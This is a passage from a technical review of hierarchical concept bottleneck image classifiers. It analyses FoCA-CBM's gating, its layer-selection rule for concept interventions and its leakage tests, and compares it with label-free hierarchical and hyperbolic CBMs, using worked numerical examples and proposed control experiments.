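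Suppose the last layer gives the true class a score of 4, but the early layer nearly rules it out with a gate of 0.1. Its final score is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Another class with a score of 3 and a gate of 0.9 gets 2.7, so the network predicts that class. If the tester corrects the early concepts and this raises the true class's gate to 0.9, its final score becomes 3.6 and the prediction is correct.

In this example, the last layer already gave the true class a higher score than the rival, and the early edit only stopped the gate from suppressing it. If the last layer had given the true class a score of 2, even a gate of 1 would have left it below the rival, so the edit would also have had to lower the rival's gate.

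Negative scores behave differently because a smaller gate raises them towards zero. If the last layer gives a class a score of −4, a gate of 0.9 makes it −3.6, while a gate of 0.1, which rules the class out early, makes it −0.4. The ruled-out class would then beat a class with a last-layer score of −1 that the early layer kept with a gate of 0.9, since that class ends up at −0.9. An early edit can therefore favour a class in the early layer, as the concept's name implies, and still lower its final score.

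The size of the effect also depends on the gate's starting value. Suppose switching on a concept adds 1 to a class's early score, and the last layer's score is 4. If the early score was 0, the gate rises from 0.50 to 0.73 and the final score rises by 0.92. If the early score was 5, the gate was already above 0.99 and the final score rises by about 0.02. The early head uses the concept equally in both cases, so the tester should record the changes in both the early and final scores to avoid a false failure.

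Without the gate, accuracy fell from 91.92% to 88.19% on ImageNet100 and from 79.70% to 77.19% on CIFAR-100, but only from 92.20% to 91.85% on AwA2. Early edits would also have no effect on the final class in that version, because they affect it only through the gate.

### Choosing which layer to edit

Vemuri and colleagues reason that a severe mistake should be fixed by correcting general concepts. If the model confuses a dog with an elephant, the error probably lies in those concepts, whereas confusing a dog with a cat calls for correcting specific ones. They judge severity by following the true class through the groups that successive layers predict.

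According to the text, the tester next edits the deepest layer whose predicted group still contains the true class, but in the figure's example, the tester edits the layer where the true class is missing. If the group predicted at layer 1 contains the true class and the group predicted at layer 2 does not, the tester would edit layer 1 according to the text and layer 2 according to the figure.

The figure's version of the rule is more consistent with how the gate works. A class that survives layer 1 already has a fairly open gate there, so editing that layer can add little. Anyone repeating the experiment should say which rule they used.

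The rule also assumes that a class ruled out at one layer stays ruled out at later layers. The researchers report that such classes rarely return, and they prove that a return is unlikely when the training loss is close to its minimum. But the multiplication doesn't prevent it. If a class counts as predicted when the sigmoid of its gated score is at least 0.5, any positive gated score is enough. The true class in the example had a gated score of 0.4, whose sigmoid is 0.60, so it would return at the last layer despite its gate of 0.1.

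With either version, the tester needs the true label to choose the layer. This is fine for an experiment, but a user who already knows that the picture shows a dog doesn't need to correct the concepts. Someone who knows only that it shows an animal could still correct the general layer, although they couldn't apply the rule as stated.

### The comparison with last-layer edits

The main test used four random sets of misclassified ImageNet100 images. Vemuri and colleagues made 20 interventions per image, changing randomly chosen concepts either at the layer selected for each error or always at the last layer, and averaged the results over 10 trials. In all four sets, selecting the layer for each error corrected more predictions than always using the last layer.

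The gate makes this outcome more likely. In the worked example, the true class had a last-layer score of 4 and a gate of 0.1. To overtake the rival's 2.7 with last-layer edits alone, the tester would have to raise that score from 4 to above 27. The selection rule selects errors in which an early layer has ruled out the true class, which are the errors where the gate weakens last-layer edits most. An ordinary CBM has no such gate, so the result can't be applied to one.

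The number of concepts in each layer also affects the result. The last ImageNet100 layer has 700 concepts, and a class has about 18 of them. If each intervention corrects one randomly chosen concept, only about one in 39 will involve a concept that the class has, so a set of 20 interventions will include about 0.5 of these on average. Most of the others will mark an absent concept as absent, which the model has usually done already. One published example lowers "slender body" from 0.033 to 0.

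The general layer has fewer concepts than the last layer. Every step up the lattice adds at least one class, so a concept at level 5 must belong to at least five classes. With 100 classes and about 18 concepts each, the table has about 1,800 entries, so at most 360 concepts can belong to five or more classes. Twenty edits therefore cover at least 5.6% of the general layer in the most accurate version, compared with 2.9% of the last layer. Each general concept also affects more classes.

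The researchers ran a second comparison on the whole test set, in which they set randomly chosen concepts to their annotated values. Edits to the general layer again gave the largest gain in accuracy per edit. This is better evidence that intervening on the general layer is useful, because the test set includes correct predictions that an edit could spoil, and nobody has to choose a layer for each image. But the annotations come from the class table, so the edits may be supplying the class, as in the earlier example of class codes.

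A tester could remove much of the uncertainty by editing the same concepts at both layers, which is possible because the lists are nested and every general concept also appears in the last layer. The tester should also run a third version that edits both layers at once, because the effects multiply. For example, the correction might open the true class's gate from 0.1 to 0.9 in the early layer and raise its score from 4 to 5 in the last.

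| Edit | Final score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | |
| Early layer only | 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 | +3.2 |
| Last layer only | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Both layers | 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 | +4.1 |

When the gate is open, the same edit to the last layer adds 0.9, so a tester who looked only at the third row would wrongly think that the last head hardly uses the concept.

### Switching off one per cent of the concepts

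Vemuri and colleagues also tested for leakage by switching off a random 1% of the concepts and measuring the fall in accuracy. They compared the lattice with a two-level hierarchy that GPT-4 generated from the same table of classes and concepts.

| Hierarchy | ImageNet100, before / after | AwA2, before / after | CIFAR-100, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 91.88% / 60.57% | 92.13% / 91.51% | 79.47% / 51.06% |
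| GPT-4 | 91.47% / 89.20% | 92.67% / 92.30% | 80.35% / 76.16% |

They conclude that the GPT-4 version leaks a lot of information, since it can do without some of its concepts, and that the lattice version leaks little.

The AwA2 results are weak evidence either way. One per cent of the dataset's 85 concepts is less than one concept, so the edit changed at most one value. On the other two datasets, the edit removed seven of 700 concepts.

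Seven missing concepts should barely affect a model that uses its concepts well and has no leakage. The bottom level of the ImageNet100 lattice has exactly one node for each of the 100 classes, so no class's list of concepts contains another's. Any two classes differ in at least two concepts, because each has one that the other lacks. The chance that a random seven of the 700 concepts include both is below 1 in 10,000. Across the 99 other classes, the total chance is still below 1%, so a classifier given the true values of the remaining 693 concepts would confuse fewer than 1% of the images.

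Real concept predictions contain errors, so some further loss is understandable. But a fall of 31 points suggests a fragile model whose class scores depend heavily on a few values or are distorted by the values the edit inserts.

The second possibility is worth checking because the class heads receive logits. A concept with a predicted probability of 0.03 has a logit of about −3.5. If switching it off meant setting its logit to 0, the edit would instead raise the absent concept's probability to 0.5. This could explain why so many predictions changed. If the seven concepts came from the last layer, only about one image in six would have had any of them, yet about a third of the correct predictions were lost. Setting the logit to a value typical of absent concepts would show whether fewer correct predictions are lost.

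The GPT-4 version's small loss may come from redundancy rather than leakage, for example if "feathers", "wings" and "a beak" are all evidence for the same bird classes. Leakage can also make a model more sensitive to removal, because if the encoder spreads a class code across several values, removing one can destroy the whole code.

The training results give some reason to suspect leakage in the lattice version too. On ImageNet100, joint training reached 91.88%, sequential training 86.69% and independent training 77.54%. Vemuri and colleagues plausibly attribute the differences to errors that build up from layer to layer and to the lack of feedback from the classes, but leakage would also produce this ordering.

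The most accurate ImageNet100 model also used a concept-loss weight of only 0.01. Raising the weight to 1 increased concept accuracy from 88.48% to 95.21% and lowered class accuracy by a few points. Even 95.21% is hard to interpret, because marking all 700 concepts as absent would be about 97.4% accurate. Anyone who plans to edit this model should first check how well it detects concepts that are present.

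The held-back concepts that Almudévar and colleagues used would test leakage more directly than removing 1% of the concepts, which leaves any information hidden in the other 99% in place.

### General and specific concepts at the same depth

Two other models from 2026 also have general and specific concepts but don't place them at different depths. They show how much a concept hierarchy can help without an earlier concept layer.

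Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, train two concept layers side by side on the same backbone features. One supports a broad prediction such as "dog" and the other a specific one such as "Tibetan mastiff". GPT-4 supplies the concepts, and also the broad categories if the dataset has none. For ImageNet, it sorted the 1,000 classes into 61 broad categories. The loss is lower when the two predictions agree, but the broad concepts do not feed into the specific class scores.

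The paper shows two corrections. In the first, the concept "a bell" led the model to predict "church" for a bell tower, so the user lowered that concept's weight for "church" and raised it for "bell tower". In the second, the model got both the broad category and the specific class wrong. The user corrected the category and then restricted the specific prediction to classes within it.

The first correction changes the class head for every future image. The second removes all classes outside the chosen category, and they can't return. Neither overwrites a concept value. A closed gate in FoCA-CBM is also meant to remove classes, but those classes can still return with a score near zero.

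Xie and colleagues leave a standardised quantitative test to future work because they consider the choice of concepts to correct subjective. But their published results already show a limit on what the second kind of correction could achieve. On ImageNet, the specific prediction was correct for 75.54% of images and fell within the right category for 87.77%. About half of the errors, affecting 12.2% of images, were therefore outside the right category, and supplying the category could fix at most those. The rest were confusions within a category, such as one breed of dog for another, which restricting the prediction to that category can't fix.

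Supplying the true category also can't make a correct prediction wrong. Accuracy would rise even if every concept had a meaningless name, so the gain wouldn't be evidence about the concepts.

Restricting the classes to those in the model's own broad prediction would probably lower accuracy. The broad head was right for 81.50% of ImageNet images, while the specific head's prediction implied the right broad category for 87.77%. General concepts don't necessarily make general decisions more reliable, at least when both layers use the same features.

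*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) goes further and puts all the concepts in one layer. It uses a pretrained vision-language model, HyCoCLIP, that places images and phrases in a hyperbolic space. Room in this space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which suits hierarchies because they branch into more and more items. General concepts lie near the centre and specific ones further out.

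Each concept has a cone that opens away from the centre, and images that show the concept should fall inside it. The cone's half-angle is

ω = arcsin(2K/(√κ · r)),

where r is the concept's distance measure, K = 0.04 sets the width, and κ = 0.1 describes the curvature. At r = 0.27, the smallest value the researchers keep, the half-angle is about 70°. At r = 0.5 it is about 30°. If φ is the angle between the image and the cone's axis, the concept value is

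max(0, η − φ/ω),

where η controls how easily a concept becomes active. Suppose "building" has the wide cone and "school" the narrow one, and an image lies 42° from the axis of each. With η = 1.2, "building" gets 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. "School" gets 0, because 42/30 is 1.4, which exceeds η.

When a user switches off a general concept, the model also switches off the concepts whose phrases fall inside the general concept's cone. For example, removing "building" would also remove "school". The tolerance for counting a phrase as inside the cone grows with r, following a trend the researchers fitted to 10,000 pairs of terms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database.

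They tested this on misclassified images by gradually suppressing concepts that contributed to the wrong prediction. When they suppressed strong contributors that the ground truth marked as absent, the hyperbolic model switched to the correct class for 19% more images than a label-free CBM did. Suppressing random concepts hardly changed its confidence.

The result shows that targeted edits work well in the hyperbolic model, but not that the hierarchy is the reason. The two models also compute concept values differently, and one edit to the hyperbolic model may suppress many concepts. Repeating the test on the hyperbolic model without letting edits spread to other concepts would separate these effects. A second control could suppress the target along with randomly chosen active concepts, matching the number that spreading would have suppressed.

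Uyterlinde and colleagues added WordNet's hierarchy to the label-free model and found no measurable benefit. They see this as a sign that the hyperbolic space captures relationships that WordNet lacks. But only 101 of the 613 CIFAR-100 concepts appear in WordNet, and none of the top contributors had valid children there, so this version had almost nothing to spread.

A child concept can also be active when its parent is not, though the geometry might suggest otherwise. On SUN397, a set of scene photographs, the researchers measured how often active child concepts had active parents. At the loosest setting, η = 1.5, 84% did, compared with 63% in the label-free model. At η = 1.2, only 17% did, compared with 8%. A user who wants to switch off "building" at that setting will often find it already inactive while "school" is still active.

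Spreading an edit to related concepts can save work when correcting predictions, but in a test of how the head uses "building", it causes the same problem as the covariance update in stochastic CBMs. This is another reason to run each edit with the spreading switched off as well.

### Separating depth from generality

Vemuri and colleagues built a variant that is close to the control needed for their intervention experiment. It uses the same lattice levels but stacks all the concept layers after the backbone, so the general concepts no longer take input from an earlier block. The table compares its class accuracy with that of the full model and an ordinary CBM.

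| Model | ImageNet100 | AwA2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 88.27% | 90.36% | 76.63% |
| Lattice concepts, all after the backbone | 88.36% | 88.26% | 82.41% |
| FoCA-CBM | 91.88% | 92.13% | 79.47% |

Networks with concepts spread over different depths were more accurate on ImageNet100 and AwA2 and less accurate on CIFAR-100. Depth isn't the only difference even in this comparison, because the stacked variant has no gate and its later concept layers take input from the earlier ones. An edit to a general concept would therefore pass through the specific concepts before reaching the class prediction.

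A cleaner experiment would keep the gate and the two class heads but have both concept encoders read the last block. If editing the general layer still corrected more errors than editing the other concept layer, the general layer's earlier position in the original network would not be the reason. A second model could then be trained with the same concept list at both depths. Editing "animal" and "long red legs" at each depth would show whether the better layer to edit depends on how general the concept is.

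Both experiments should match the number of concepts per layer and include shuffled concepts at each layer, because in a gated model a large edit to the wrong concepts can also open the true class's gate.
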